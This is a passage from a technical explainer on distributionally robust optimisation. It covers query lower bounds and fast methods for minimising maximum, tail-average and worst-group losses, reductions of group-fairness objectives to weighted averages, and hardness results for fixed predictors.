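In the proof, $T$ of the $n$ losses form a hidden chain. Let $w$ have $T$ coordinates and fix $w_0=1/\sqrt T$. For $i$ from 1 to $T$, loss $i$ depends only on the gap between $w_i$ and $w_{i-1}$. It is zero while the gap is tiny and then grows at half the rate of the gap. The other $n-T$ losses are always zero. Setting every coordinate to $1/\sqrt T$ makes every gap zero, so the lowest possible maximum loss is zero.

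Training starts with every coordinate at zero. At that point only loss 1 is positive, because only its gap involves the fixed value $w_0$. All the other losses are flat, so querying them gives no information about which way to move. The losses come in random order, so finding loss 1 takes a number of queries proportional to $n$. Its gradient then moves $w_1$, which opens a gap between $w_1$ and $w_2$ and makes loss 2 positive. Finding loss 2 requires another search through the data, as does finding each later loss in the chain.

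An algorithm that has not reached the last link still has $w_T$ close to zero. The coordinates fall from $1/\sqrt T$ to nearly zero over $T$ links, so at least one gap between consecutive coordinates is about $1/T^{3/2}$ or larger, and the maximum loss is of the same order. The chain can therefore have about $\epsilon^{-2/3}$ links before the remaining error drops below $\epsilon$. The proof also rotates the coordinates at random in a high-dimensional space to rule out lucky guesses. The flat stretch in each loss stops small accidental movements from revealing the next link.

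At $\epsilon=0.001$ the chain in the proof has 25 links, and the proof guarantees only about $n/16$ queries for each. It therefore shows that at least about one and a half passes are needed, not the 100 we would get by ignoring the constants. The proof does establish the rate of growth, so making $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller multiplies the required number of passes by 100.

A single overlooked example in a billion can determine the maximum loss, but it would hardly affect the average, because each of the $n$ losses has a weight of only $1/n$.

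### Turning a maximum back into an average

Carmon and colleagues also found a method whose cost grows with $n$ at the rate of their lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. It begins by replacing the maximum with a smoother function, the *softmax*:

$$\epsilon'\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i(w)/\epsilon'},\qquad \epsilon'=\frac{\epsilon}{2\log n}.$$

This is within $\epsilon/2$ of the maximum. It equals the tilted loss with $t=1/\epsilon'$ plus a constant. For a million examples and $\epsilon=0.001$, $t$ is about 28,000.

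The gradient of the softmax is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell_i(w)/\epsilon'}$. Computing the weights requires all $n$ losses, so the method makes one full pass to compute them at the centre $\bar w$ of a ball of radius $\epsilon'$. Inside the ball, no loss differs from its value at the centre by more than $\epsilon'$, so each exponential changes by a factor of at most $e\approx2.7$. The method can therefore draw single examples with the probabilities computed at the centre and multiply each gradient by $e^{(\ell_i(w)-\ell_i(\bar w))/\epsilon'}$ to correct for the change in that example's loss.

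These corrected gradients are unbiased estimates of the gradient of a weighted average that has the same lowest point in the ball as the softmax. Within the ball, the algorithm can therefore minimise this average instead of the maximum, so small batches work again.

A search that moved one radius at a time would need about $1/\epsilon'$ balls to cross the region. Momentum carries it further between balls and reduces the number to about $\epsilon^{-2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. With one full pass per ball, this gives the $n\,\epsilon^{-2/3}$ term. The sampling inside the balls adds $\epsilon^{-8/3}$, which Asi, Carmon and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods*, cut to $\epsilon^{-2}$. The total of

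$$n\,\epsilon^{-2/3}+\epsilon^{-2}$$

matches the lower bound, so for losses with no guaranteed smoothness the question is settled up to logarithmic factors.

Asi and colleagues conclude that the maximum is no harder to minimise than the average when $n$ is well below $\epsilon^{-4/3}$, because the second term then dominates. At $\epsilon=0.001$ this threshold is 10,000 examples. With a billion examples and the same $\epsilon$, minimising the maximum takes about 100 billion queries, while minimising the average takes about a million.

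These savings require randomness. A deterministic method can need $n/\epsilon^2$ queries in the worst case, and so can any method that always evaluates every loss at the same point. Minimising the maximum loss also requires the loss values, whereas SGD can minimise an average from gradients alone. Suppose $\ell_i(w)=a_i-w_i$, where the $a_i$ are the numbers from 1 to $n$ in an unknown order. The gradients don't depend on the $a_i$, so an algorithm can't use them to identify the worst example.

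This method is unlikely to be practical for training models soon. The balls are tiny, so progress is slow at the start, and choosing the size of the momentum steps requires solving many subproblems that make no progress themselves. Asi and colleagues present their estimator as a tool for proofs and ran no experiments. The results show what is possible, and that better programming could not remove the dependence on $n$.

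Smooth losses can require fewer passes. Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2023), in *A Whole New Ball Game*, reduced the cost for these losses to $n\,\epsilon^{-1/3}+\epsilon^{-2}$, or about ten passes at $\epsilon=0.001$ when $n$ is large. They approximate each loss by a straight-line extrapolation from the centre of the ball. The error grows with the square of the distance, so the radius can be about $\sqrt\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$, and fewer balls are needed. Evaluating every extrapolation at each step would take as much computation as a full pass, so they use a data structure to estimate the extrapolations. For large $n$, the number of queries is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For smaller $n$, the $\epsilon^{-2}$ term leaves a gap above the known lower bound.

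### Tail averages

The tail average is taken over the worst 10% or 1% of examples, so a random batch has a fair chance of containing some of them. Its formula from earlier is also an average over examples once we fix the threshold $c$. We can therefore treat $c$ as another adjustable number and run SGD on $w$ and $c$ together. *Lower- and upper-$C^2$ integrands* (2026) sets out this approach. The computation required is about $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$, because the formula multiplies the gradients of tail examples by $1/\alpha$ and the computation SGD needs grows with the square of the gradients' size. For the worst 10%, this is a hundred times the computation needed for the average.

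In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) reduced the factor from a hundred to ten. Their simplest method takes a gradient step to reduce the tail average of each random batch, which means sorting the batch's losses and training only on the highest ones.

The batch value is biased, but mildly. In the four-loss example, the worst half has a mean of $(4+10)/2=7$, while the worse member of a random pair has an expected loss of 6.67. The shortfall is 0.33, compared with 3.33 for the maximum. It arises because each batch sets its own threshold $c$ at whatever value makes its tail average lowest, and those values are lower on average than one threshold shared by all batches would give. For batches of $b$ examples with losses between 0 and $B$, Levy and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order

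$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha b}}.$$

Here $\alpha b$ is the number of tail examples in a typical batch. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a thousand examples per batch, about 100 are tail examples, and the bias is at most around a tenth of $B$. The size of the full dataset has no effect. If the losses are spread out without large jumps, the bias falls faster, in proportion to $1/b$.

Very high accuracy would still require very large batches, so the same researchers used a technique called *multilevel Monte Carlo*. It starts with the gradient on a small batch, then draws a larger batch of random size, with each further doubling half as likely. It computes the gradient on the whole larger batch, subtracts the average of the gradients on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that size. It adds the result to the first gradient as a correction. In expectation, the terms for the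 smaller batches cancel, leaving the expected gradient of the largest batch allowed. The average number of examples drawn grows only with the logarithm of that largest batch's size.

The resulting cost is about

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\epsilon^2},$$

which depends neither on the number of examples nor on the number of parameters. Levy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors if it learns about the data only by drawing examples at random. Only about one draw in $1/\alpha$ comes from the tail, and the rest carry almost no information about it. With $\alpha=1$ the formula gives the cost of the average. With $\alpha=1/n$ the tail is a single example, and the cost is $n/\epsilon^2$, the same as for the simplest method of minimising the maximum.

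That limit does not apply to an algorithm that can return to particular examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) extends the ball method to a wide family of robust objectives, including tail averages of any size, with computation that scales as $n\,\epsilon^{-2/3}+\epsilon^{-2}$. With a million examples and $\epsilon=0.001$, this requires less computation than random sampling once the tail is smaller than about 1%. The method also covers the maximum over groups, but when there are few groups, older methods already need only about $1/\epsilon^2$ computation per group.

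The table gives the lowest of these bounds at $\epsilon=0.001$, for convex losses that are not assumed to be smooth. The bounds are in evaluations of single examples and omit constants and logarithms.

| What is minimised | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples | 1 billion examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
| Tail average, worst 10% | $2\times10^6$ | $10^7$ | $10^7$ |
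| Tail average, worst 1% | $2\times10^6$ | $10^8$ | $10^8$ |
| Maximum | $2\times10^6$ | $10^8$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Maximum, full pass at every step | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ |

### What small batches saved in practice

Levy and colleagues tested small batches on tail averages and two related robust objectives. They trained linear classifiers on features from existing neural networks, using a set of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Getting within 2% of the best value of the training objective took 9 to 16 times as much work with the full-batch method as with batches of 50 to 5,000 examples on the digits, and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet. For one of the objectives, small batches cut training time on ImageNet from 380 minutes to 16.5.

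These figures compare two ways of minimising a robust objective. They do not measure how much more such an objective costs than the average.

The bias was much less harmful than the worst-case bound allows. In nearly every experiment it was already small with batches of just over 10 examples. The multilevel method, which has the better guarantee, did worse, because its gradients varied so much that training converged slowly.

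The choice of loss mattered again in the results for the trained classifiers. On the digits, the robust objectives cut the worst subgroup's cross-entropy by 17.5% to 27% compared with average-loss training, with little harm to the average, but improved that subgroup's accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet's ten worst categories, the loss fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy rose by about four percentage points, while the average loss rose by up to 10% and overall accuracy fell by about one point. The researchers conclude that robust training is more likely to help when the predicted probabilities matter, and not just the top-ranked answer.

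### Objectives that cost more, and recent progress

Convexity alone does not make an objective cheap. Jia, Lan and Zhang (2024), in *Nearly Optimal $L_p$ Risk Minimization*, study the mean plus a penalty for losses above it:

$$\mathbb E[\ell]+c\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[(\ell-\mathbb E[\ell])_+^{\,p}\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 0<c\le1,\; p>1.$$

With $p=2$, the penalty resembles a standard deviation that counts only losses above the average. An algorithm that can only draw random examples needs about $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients in the worst case, or $10^{12}$ at $\epsilon=0.001$, and a proven lower bound nearly matches this. For general $p$, the number is about $\epsilon^{-2p}$.

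The difficulty comes from the square root outside the expectation. A square root is infinitely steep at zero, so when the penalty at the best model is close to zero, a small error in estimating the quantity under the root causes a large error in the objective. This happens when hardly any example has a loss above the mean under the best model. If the penalty is well above zero, the computation needed returns to about $\epsilon^{-2}$.

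Another open case is a robust objective studied by Levy and colleagues, which is the average loss under the worst reweighting of the examples, within a limit $\rho$ on the squared deviation from equal weights. Their method needs about $\rho/\epsilon^3$ gradient evaluations to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, while the known lower bound is $\rho/\epsilon^2$.

Newer work on the tail average has mostly made training easier to tune. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (2023) replaces the SGD step on $w$ and $c$ with one that uses more of the loss's known structure. The error after $T$ steps falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, as with SGD, but separate settings for $w$ and $c$ let the method work the same way whatever the loss's units.

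Changing the objective slightly can reduce the computation further. Suppose an adversary chooses the weights on the examples but incurs a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the adversary's best choice turns the objective into the tilted loss with $t=1/\lambda$. *Drago* (2024) develops a variance-reduction method for a broad class of such penalised problems. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* gives the computation required by that method as about $n\sqrt n\log(1/\epsilon)$ and proves about $n\log(1/\epsilon)$ for a simpler method with penalties on both the weights and the model's parameters. Because $\epsilon$ now appears only inside a logarithm, each further digit of accuracy adds a fixed number of passes. However,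 these expressions omit constants that grow as the penalties shrink and the objective approaches the maximum.

Levy and colleagues' bounds on batch bias and variance still hold for neural networks, but the proof that training reaches the best model does not, because it requires convexity. Variance reduction also tends to work badly in deep learning. It requires the loss on each example to remain the same function throughout training, but practitioners randomly crop or distort images, and many networks process each example differently depending on the rest of its batch. Some versions also store a gradient for every example, which is impractical for a model with millions of parameters.

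The same work on practical deep learning proposes an optimiser, ALSO, to deal with these problems. At each step it uses one small batch to update both the model and the weights on examples or groups. The model update follows Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The weights change gradually because a high loss early in training may only mean that the model has not yet learned much. A KL penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a single group. ALSO is proven to converge for smooth non-convex losses. For such losses, convergence does not guarantee that the final model is close to the best one, which is also true of average-loss training.

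## Proofs that group objectives reduce to weighted averages

The methods in the previous section change the training procedure to suit the objective. Another approach keeps an existing average-loss procedure and changes only the weights on the examples, so its cost is the number of times the procedure has to run. From a proof of this kind, Alabi and colleagues conclude that objectives over a small number of groups are "not significantly harder" to optimise than the average. For the worst-group objective, the argument requires four things:

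- Developers can list the groups in advance, and the list is short enough to go through one by one.
- The training data records which groups each example belongs to. The finished model does not need this information.
- A weighted-average solver exists for the chosen class of models.
- Either the losses are convex in the model's parameters or developers accept a randomised predictor.

For other objectives, the aggregator must also be convex, and it must never fall when a group's loss rises.

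### A game over group weights

As with the mixtures of groups described earlier, the largest group loss equals the largest weighted average of the group losses:

$$\max_g L_g(h)=\max_{\lambda}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\lambda_g L_g(h),$$

where the weights $\lambda_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. Minimising the worst-group loss becomes a game in which a learner picks a model and a regulator then picks the weights that make it look worst. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives conditions under which the order of play makes no difference:

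$$\min_h\max_\lambda\sum_g\lambda_gL_g(h)=\max_\lambda\min_h\sum_g\lambda_gL_g(h).$$

On the right-hand side, the weights are fixed before the learner chooses a model, so the learner only has to minimise a weighted average. The solver can do this by giving example $i$ the weight $v_i=\sum_{g\ni i}\lambda_g/n_g$, summed over the groups that contain it. Groups can overlap, because a patient who belongs to both a hospital and an age band gets weight from each.

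The theorem applies if the losses are convex and the set of allowed parameters is convex, closed and bounded. It also applies if the learner may randomise among models, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities. Without convexity or randomisation, the two sides can differ, as with the earlier pair of models with group losses of (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the left side is 1 and the right side is ½.

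### Why 461 rounds are enough

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) finds the right weights by repeated retraining. In each round, the solver returns the best model $h_t$ for the current weights. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g(h_t)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The final predictor picks one of the $T$ models at random, with equal probability.

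With equal starting weights, those two models have the same weighted loss in the first round, so the solver can return either. If it returns the model with losses (0, 1), group B's weight rises, so the solver returns the other model in the next round. The weights are then equal again. The rounds keep alternating, so the final predictor picks each model with probability 1/2.

To see how many rounds the method needs in general, let $V$ be the lowest worst-group loss that any randomised predictor can reach, and let all losses lie between 0 and 1. Leave out the rescaling and start every group at a weight of 1, for a total of $K$. Each round multiplies the total by $\sum_g\lambda_g e^{\eta L_g(h_t)}$. By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most

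$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_g\lambda_gL_g(h_t)+\eta^2/8\Big).$$

The weighted loss in this expression is at most $V$. A predictor that achieves $V$ has no group loss above $V$, so its weighted loss is at most $V$ too, and the solver's model does at least as well. After $T$ rounds the total is therefore at most $K e^{\eta TV+\eta^2T/8}$. But the total includes the weight of each group $g$, which has grown to $e^{\eta\sum_tL_g(h_t)}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

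$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_g(h_t)\;\le\;V+\frac{\ln K}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is group $g$'s expected loss under the final predictor, and the bound holds for every group. The best step size is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$. To come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, it is enough to run

$$T=\frac{\ln K}{2\epsilon^2}$$

rounds. For 10 groups and $\epsilon=0.05$, that is 461 rounds. For 1,000 groups it is 1,382, so a hundred times as many groups require only three times as many rounds.

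Greater precision takes many more rounds. If the losses are error rates, $\epsilon=0.05$ means five percentage points, and guaranteeing a result within one point for 10 groups takes 11,513 rounds. Each round is a complete training run. That many runs are practical for a small linear regression, which may train in milliseconds, but not for a large neural network. Developers can often stop sooner, though, because the bound is for the worst case. For any weights, the solver's lowest weighted loss is a lower bound on $V$, so once the current predictor's worst-group loss is close to the highest lower bound found so far, further rounds can't reduce it much.

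The proof assumes equal starting weights. Diana and colleagues' algorithm starts from each group's share of the data instead, so its first model minimises the ordinary average loss. The same argument then gives a bound with $\ln(1/p)$ in place of $\ln K$, where $p$ is the smallest share. A single group with 0.1% of the data therefore raises the bound as much as 1,000 groups would with equal starting weights.

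Alabi and colleagues point out that a mixture of at most $K+1$ models can reproduce the same group losses as the mixture of all 461, so 11 models are enough for 10 groups. With convex losses, one model is enough, because averaging the parameters of all the models gives a model whose loss on each group is no higher than the mixture's.

If the solver is imperfect but its models are always within $\tau$ of the lowest weighted loss, the final error is at most $\epsilon+\tau$. However, the reduction does not make an already hard problem easy. Diana and colleagues prove their guarantee for least-squares regression, which has exact solvers. For classification errors, no efficient solver is known in general, so they use heuristics and the guarantee no longer applies.

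### The weights for the six points

For the six points, the solver's slope for a weight of $\lambda$ on group A satisfies

$$2.5\,\lambda\,(4-w)=43.5\,(1-\lambda)(w-1).$$

Average-loss training weights group A by its share of the points, $\lambda=1/3$, and returns a slope of 1.084. The worst-group slope of 1.580 requires $\lambda=0.807$, which makes each point in A count as much as 8.3 points in B. With those weights, weighted least squares returns the worst-group solution in one run.

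The weights are hard to know beforehand. A common rule of thumb gives every group the same total weight. Here that means $\lambda=1/2$, which produces a slope of 1.163 and a loss of 20.1 for A. A's loss is 21.3 under average-loss training and 14.6 under the worst-group objective, so equal weighting closes less than a fifth of the gap, because it corrects for the groups' sizes but not for B's larger inputs.

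With equal weights, the lowest weighted loss is 10.6, so no slope can bring both groups' losses below 10.6. At $\lambda=0.807$, this lower bound rises to 14.6. The slope that minimises the weighted loss there has a worst-group loss of 14.6 too, so no other slope can have a lower one.

### Updating the weights and the model together

Retraining from scratch is wasteful when the group weights have barely changed, so Sagawa and colleagues alternate small updates to the group weights and the model. Their algorithm draws a random group and a random example from it, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss, and rescales the weights. It then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight. Tracking a few extra numbers makes the algorithm less than 5% slower than ordinary SGD for the same number of passes.

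An earlier method put all the emphasis on whichever group currently had the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. With gradual changes to the weights, they could also prove convergence for convex losses. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, no loss changes faster than $G$ times the distance the parameters move, and the parameters stay within a distance $D$ of the origin. The error after $T$ steps is then of order

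$$K\sqrt{\frac{G^2D^2+\ln K}{T}}.$$

The factor of $K$ arises because each group comes up once every $K$ steps on average. Compensating for this requires multiplying each observed loss by $K$, which makes the estimates much noisier. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ can therefore take on the order of $K^2(G^2D^2+\ln K)/\epsilon^2$ steps.

Later algorithms avoid most of this noise. As Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization via a Novel Notion*, describe, they draw groups in proportion to the current weights, so the gradient needs no rescaling. Choosing which group to sample then resembles playing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem for which good strategies already exist. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) reduces the number of samples to the order of

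$$\frac{G^2D^2+K}{\epsilon^2}$$

and proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

For the average alone, the corresponding bound is $G^2D^2/\epsilon^2$, so the groups add a term to the bound instead of multiplying it. Going from the average to the worst of 10 groups multiplies the bound by 11 if $G^2D^2=1$, but raises it by only 1% if $G^2D^2=1{,}000$. Many groups greatly increase the computation mainly when training on the average would need little.

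Nguyen and colleagues note that the worst case requires groups with almost equal losses, because the algorithm must then sample all of them to find the worst. They show that if at most $\beta$ groups have losses clearly above the rest for every model, $\beta$ can replace $K$ in the formula, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 groups of which 10 stand out, the term that contained $K$ falls by a factor of 100. One of their algorithms must first draw enough examples from every group to tell which ones stand out. The number of examples grows with the number of model parameters and with the inverse square of the gap in loss between the groups, but not with $1/\epsilon$.

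Developers can also run the combined updates on neural networks, but there only experiments can show how well they work.

### Other aggregators

A convex function is the highest of all the straight lines, or in higher dimensions the planes, that lie on or below it. This gives every continuous convex aggregator a similar form:

$$F(L_1,\dots,L_K)=\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\sum_g\lambda_gL_g-F^*(\lambda)\Big\}.$$

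The function $F^*$, called the *convex conjugate* of $F$, is a penalty on the regulator's choice of weights $\lambda$. The penalty does not depend on the model, so the learner still minimises a weighted average. The table lists the weights and penalties for several aggregators, where $q_g$ is the weight of group $g$ in the plain average.

| Aggregator | Weights the regulator may choose | Charge |
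|---|---|---|
| Average | only $\lambda_g=q_g$ | none |
| Tail average over groups | $\lambda_g\le q_g/\alpha$, adding up to one | none |
| Maximum | any that add up to one | none |
| Tilted loss | any that add up to one | $\tfrac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\Vert\,q)$ |
| Power mean, $p>1$ | $\lambda_g=q_gu_g$ with $\sum_gq_gu_g^{\,p/(p-1)}\le1$ | none |

The weights in every row must be nonnegative. For the tilted loss, the regulator's best choice is $\lambda_g\propto q_ge^{tL_g}$. With $t=0.1$ on the six points, this gives A a weight of 0.67, and weighted least squares with that weight returns the tilted slope of 1.310.

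The tail average over groups is the mean loss of the $r$ worst groups if all groups count equally and $\alpha=r/K$. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) gives an algorithm for this case that draws one example from every group in each round. Its error after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\log(K/r)/T}$. With 1,000 groups, $\log(K/r)$ is 6.9 when $r=1$ and 2.3 when $r=100$.

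Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, propose seven axioms for aggregators, including convexity and monotonicity, which means that the aggregator never falls when a loss rises. If the group losses are convex in the model's parameters, these two axioms keep the whole objective convex. They also require convexity for an ethical reason, because without it, dividing the population into finer groups could lower the measured unfairness even if no predictions changed.

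A penalty on the gap between groups can violate monotonicity. For example, the objective for two equally large groups might be their average loss plus the gap between their losses. With losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the objective is $0.2+0.2=0.4$. Raising the second loss to 0.3 lowers the objective to 0.3, although one group is worse off and the other is no better off.

To minimise an objective like this, the solver would have to accept negative weights and so look for models that do *badly* on some examples. For yes-or-no classification, Alabi and colleagues handle negative weights by randomly flipping labels. An example with weight $s$ between −1 and 1 keeps its label with probability $(1+s)/2$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. The expected number of errors on the new labels equals the weighted number on the old ones, plus a constant. No similar method works for squared loss, where negative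 weights can require exponential time.

Minimising the average loss with a cap on each group's loss also reduces to minimising weighted averages. Diana and colleagues' second algorithm does this by having the regulator raise a group's weight when its loss exceeds the chosen limit and lower it when the loss is under the limit, but never below the group's share of the data. A slightly looser limit can reduce the average loss substantially. On the six points, raising the limit from 14.6 to 16 lowers the average loss from 14.6 to 11.7.

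The proven guarantee for caps is much weaker, however. It requires

$$\frac{1}{4\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac1{\epsilon^2}+2K\Big)^2$$

rounds, which is 17.6 million for 10 groups at $\epsilon=0.05$, where the worst-group objective needed 461. Much of this comes from the step sizes in the proof. With the best fixed step size, the same argument gives $K/\epsilon^4$, or 1.6 million.

### What "not significantly harder" means for non-convex aggregators

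Alabi and colleagues' main theorem covers any *Lipschitz* aggregator, convex or not. Lipschitz means that the aggregator's value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the group losses. They argue that non-convex objectives can be more natural than convex ones. For example, cutting a delivery time from 2 hours to 1 may matter more than cutting it from 48 hours to 47, and a sum of square roots, which isn't convex, captures this.

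The algorithm lays a fine grid over all possible lists of group losses and sorts the grid points by the aggregator's value. Starting with the best point, it tests whether some randomised predictor has group losses close to that point. The squared distance to a given grid point is convex, so repeated calls to the weighted-average solver can perform this test. The algorithm stops at the first point that passes. Because it checks the points from best to worst, it cannot get stuck at a local minimum.

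The number of grid points can be as high as

$$\Big(\frac5\epsilon\Big)^K K^{K/2}.$$

At $\epsilon=0.05$ this is 20,000 points for two groups and $10^{25}$ for ten, and each point can require many calls to the solver. The theorem's bound on the number of calls is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ for a *constant* number of groups, but the general method is impractical for even ten. The claim that group objectives are only modestly harder is much stronger for convex aggregators, where Alabi and colleagues show that the amount of computation is also polynomial in the number of groups. Every customer of a delivery service could then be a separate group.

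### When the group labels are missing

The tail average over individual examples can stand in for the worst-group objective if nobody has recorded the groups. Take any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, so that $n_g\ge\alpha n$. For every threshold $c$,

$$L_g\;\le\;c+\frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}(\ell_i-c)_+\;\le\;c+\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-c)_+.$$

The first step holds because replacing $\ell_i-c$ with its positive part cannot decrease the sum. The second holds because $1/n_g\le1/(\alpha n)$ and the terms added for examples outside the group are nonnegative. The right-hand side equals the tail average when $c$ is chosen to minimise it. The tail average is therefore an upper bound on the mean loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, including groups nobody has identified.

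The guarantee is weaker for groups smaller than the tail. If losses are never negative, a group that makes up a share $p<\alpha$ of the data has a mean loss of at most $\alpha/p$ times the tail average. For example, with a 10% tail, a group that makes up 5% of the data has a mean loss of at most twice the tail average.

The bound can be much higher than the worst group's loss. In the six-point example, group A is exactly a third of the data, so the tail average over the worst third is an upper bound on group A's loss. At the worst-group slope of 1.580, that tail average is 22.5, but neither group's loss is above 14.6, because the two worst points come from different groups.

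The bound covers every large enough subset of the data, including ones that no one has a reason to protect. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the 10% of examples with the highest loss may be mostly mislabelled, and training will concentrate on examples whose given labels a good model should not predict. When the loss counts errors, the bound can also be too loose to be useful. A classifier with a 4% error rate has a tail average of 0.4 at $\alpha=0.1$, which only guarantees that no group with at least a tenth of the data has an error rate above 40%.

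### Can better data replace the worst-group objective?

For convex losses, collecting data from the groups in the right proportions can reproduce the worst-group solution, just as suitable weights can. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for some mixture of the groups, the worst-group solution also has the lowest average loss.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, extend this to every *Pareto-efficient* model, meaning one for which no other model lowers a group's loss without raising another's. If the set of models and the group losses are convex, each efficient model minimises some weighted average of the group losses. They argue that this applies to neural networks too, because a sufficiently large network can approximate the average of two other networks' outputs, and cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, though not in the network's parameters. This supports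 the existence of suitable weights but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the corresponding model.

Developers can also search over the weights. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) present a method that adjusts the group weights to improve any fairness metric the user chooses, fitting the model to the weighted average for each set of weights. In their tests on employment data, adding a fairness penalty to the average loss produced models that were worse than necessary for both men and women. Searching only over weighted averages avoids this.

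The results are weaker if the losses are not convex. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that at any local minimum of the worst-group objective, the average loss over some mixture of the groups has zero slope. The losses only need to be differentiable. If no mixture had zero slope, there would be a direction in which every group's loss fell. A small step in that direction would lower the maximum, so the point could not have been a local minimum.

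Zero slope does not make the point a minimum of the average loss, however. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter and two groups:

$$L_1=\tanh(1+w),\qquad L_2=\tanh(1-w),$$

plus a tiny multiple of $w^2$ in each, which we can ignore near zero. The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. The larger of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, where both equal 0.76. With equal weights, the average loss does have zero slope there, but $w=0$ is a local *maximum*. Training on the average therefore moves away from it. At $w=2$ the average has fallen to 0.12, but the first group's loss is 0.995 and the second's is −0.76.

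Randomisation solves this particular problem. A predictor that tosses a fair coin to choose between $w=2$ and $w=-2$ gives both groups an expected loss of 0.12, compared with 0.76 for the best single model. The reduction to weighted averages works again, but its solution is now a random mixture of models rather than a single one.

Słowik and Bottou suspect that the problem is rare in very large networks, because training tends to follow paths where the loss surface is mostly flat or curves upwards, but they say that a definite conclusion needs more evidence. Another difficulty is that a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so its loss is near zero on every group. The group weights then hardly matter, and the result depends on what else limits the network's fit.

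They also prove a converse. Suppose each group $g$ has an allowance $r_g$, and training minimises the largest value of $L_g-r_g$. Any local minimum of any weighted average is then a local minimum of this objective for some choice of allowances. On the six points, the average-loss slope of 1.084 minimises this objective when A's allowance is 21.3 and B's is 0.31. Anyone using the worst-group objective therefore still has to decide how much each group's loss should count, and setting every allowance to zero is one such decision.

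In a shorter paper, *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022) recommend first training a separate model for each group and using its loss as that group's allowance, which gives the excess loss described earlier. If one of those models is unacceptable, they advise against using the worst-group objective. No weighting can make a shared model of the same type better for a group than the best model for that group alone, so developers should instead look for missing data or an unsuitable type of model.

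## Proofs of hardness with few groups

The reduction to weighted averages assumes that the learner can randomise between models, that the aggregator never falls when a group's loss rises, and that the task involves single predictions, not chains of decisions. If one of these conditions fails, training can become intractable even when minimising the average is easy. The proofs do not need a huge number of groups. Requiring a fixed predictor makes training hard with two groups for each data point, requiring equal error rates does so with two groups in total, and limiting the variance of a series of decisions does so with no groups.

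### One fixed predictor

A randomised predictor can give the same patient a different diagnosis at each visit, so a hospital might reasonably insist on a *fixed* predictor, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example of how drawing one model from the mixture and keeping it can fail badly. Suppose each of ten groups consists of a single input with a positive label, and each of ten models is wrong about a different one of these inputs. Choosing among the models at random gives every group an expected error of 10%, but any single model gets one whole group wrong. A majority vote works here because nine of the ten models are right about each input. In other cases, no fixed predictor does nearly as well as the mixture.

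A small example has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and six groups. Each pair of inputs forms two groups, one in which both inputs have the label + and one in which both have the label −. (The same input can have different correct labels if the input leaves out something that matters, such as the region a patient comes from.) With only two labels, a fixed predictor must give at least two of the three inputs the same label. If it labels $a$ and $b$ as +, it is wrong about everyone in the group where both are −. Every fixed predictor therefore has a worst-group error of 100%. Tossing a coin for each prediction gives all six groups an expected error of 50%. No predictor can have a lower worst-group error, because its expected errors on the two groups formed by the same pair always add up to 100%.

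Minimising the weighted average loss is trivial for this problem, because the solver only has to add up the weights behind each label for each input and pick the label with the larger total. Minimising the worst-group loss is harder because the model must answer yes or no. If it could report a probability and the loss were the squared error, with labels of 0 and 1, always answering ½ would give every group a loss of ¼, which is the lowest possible worst-group loss here.

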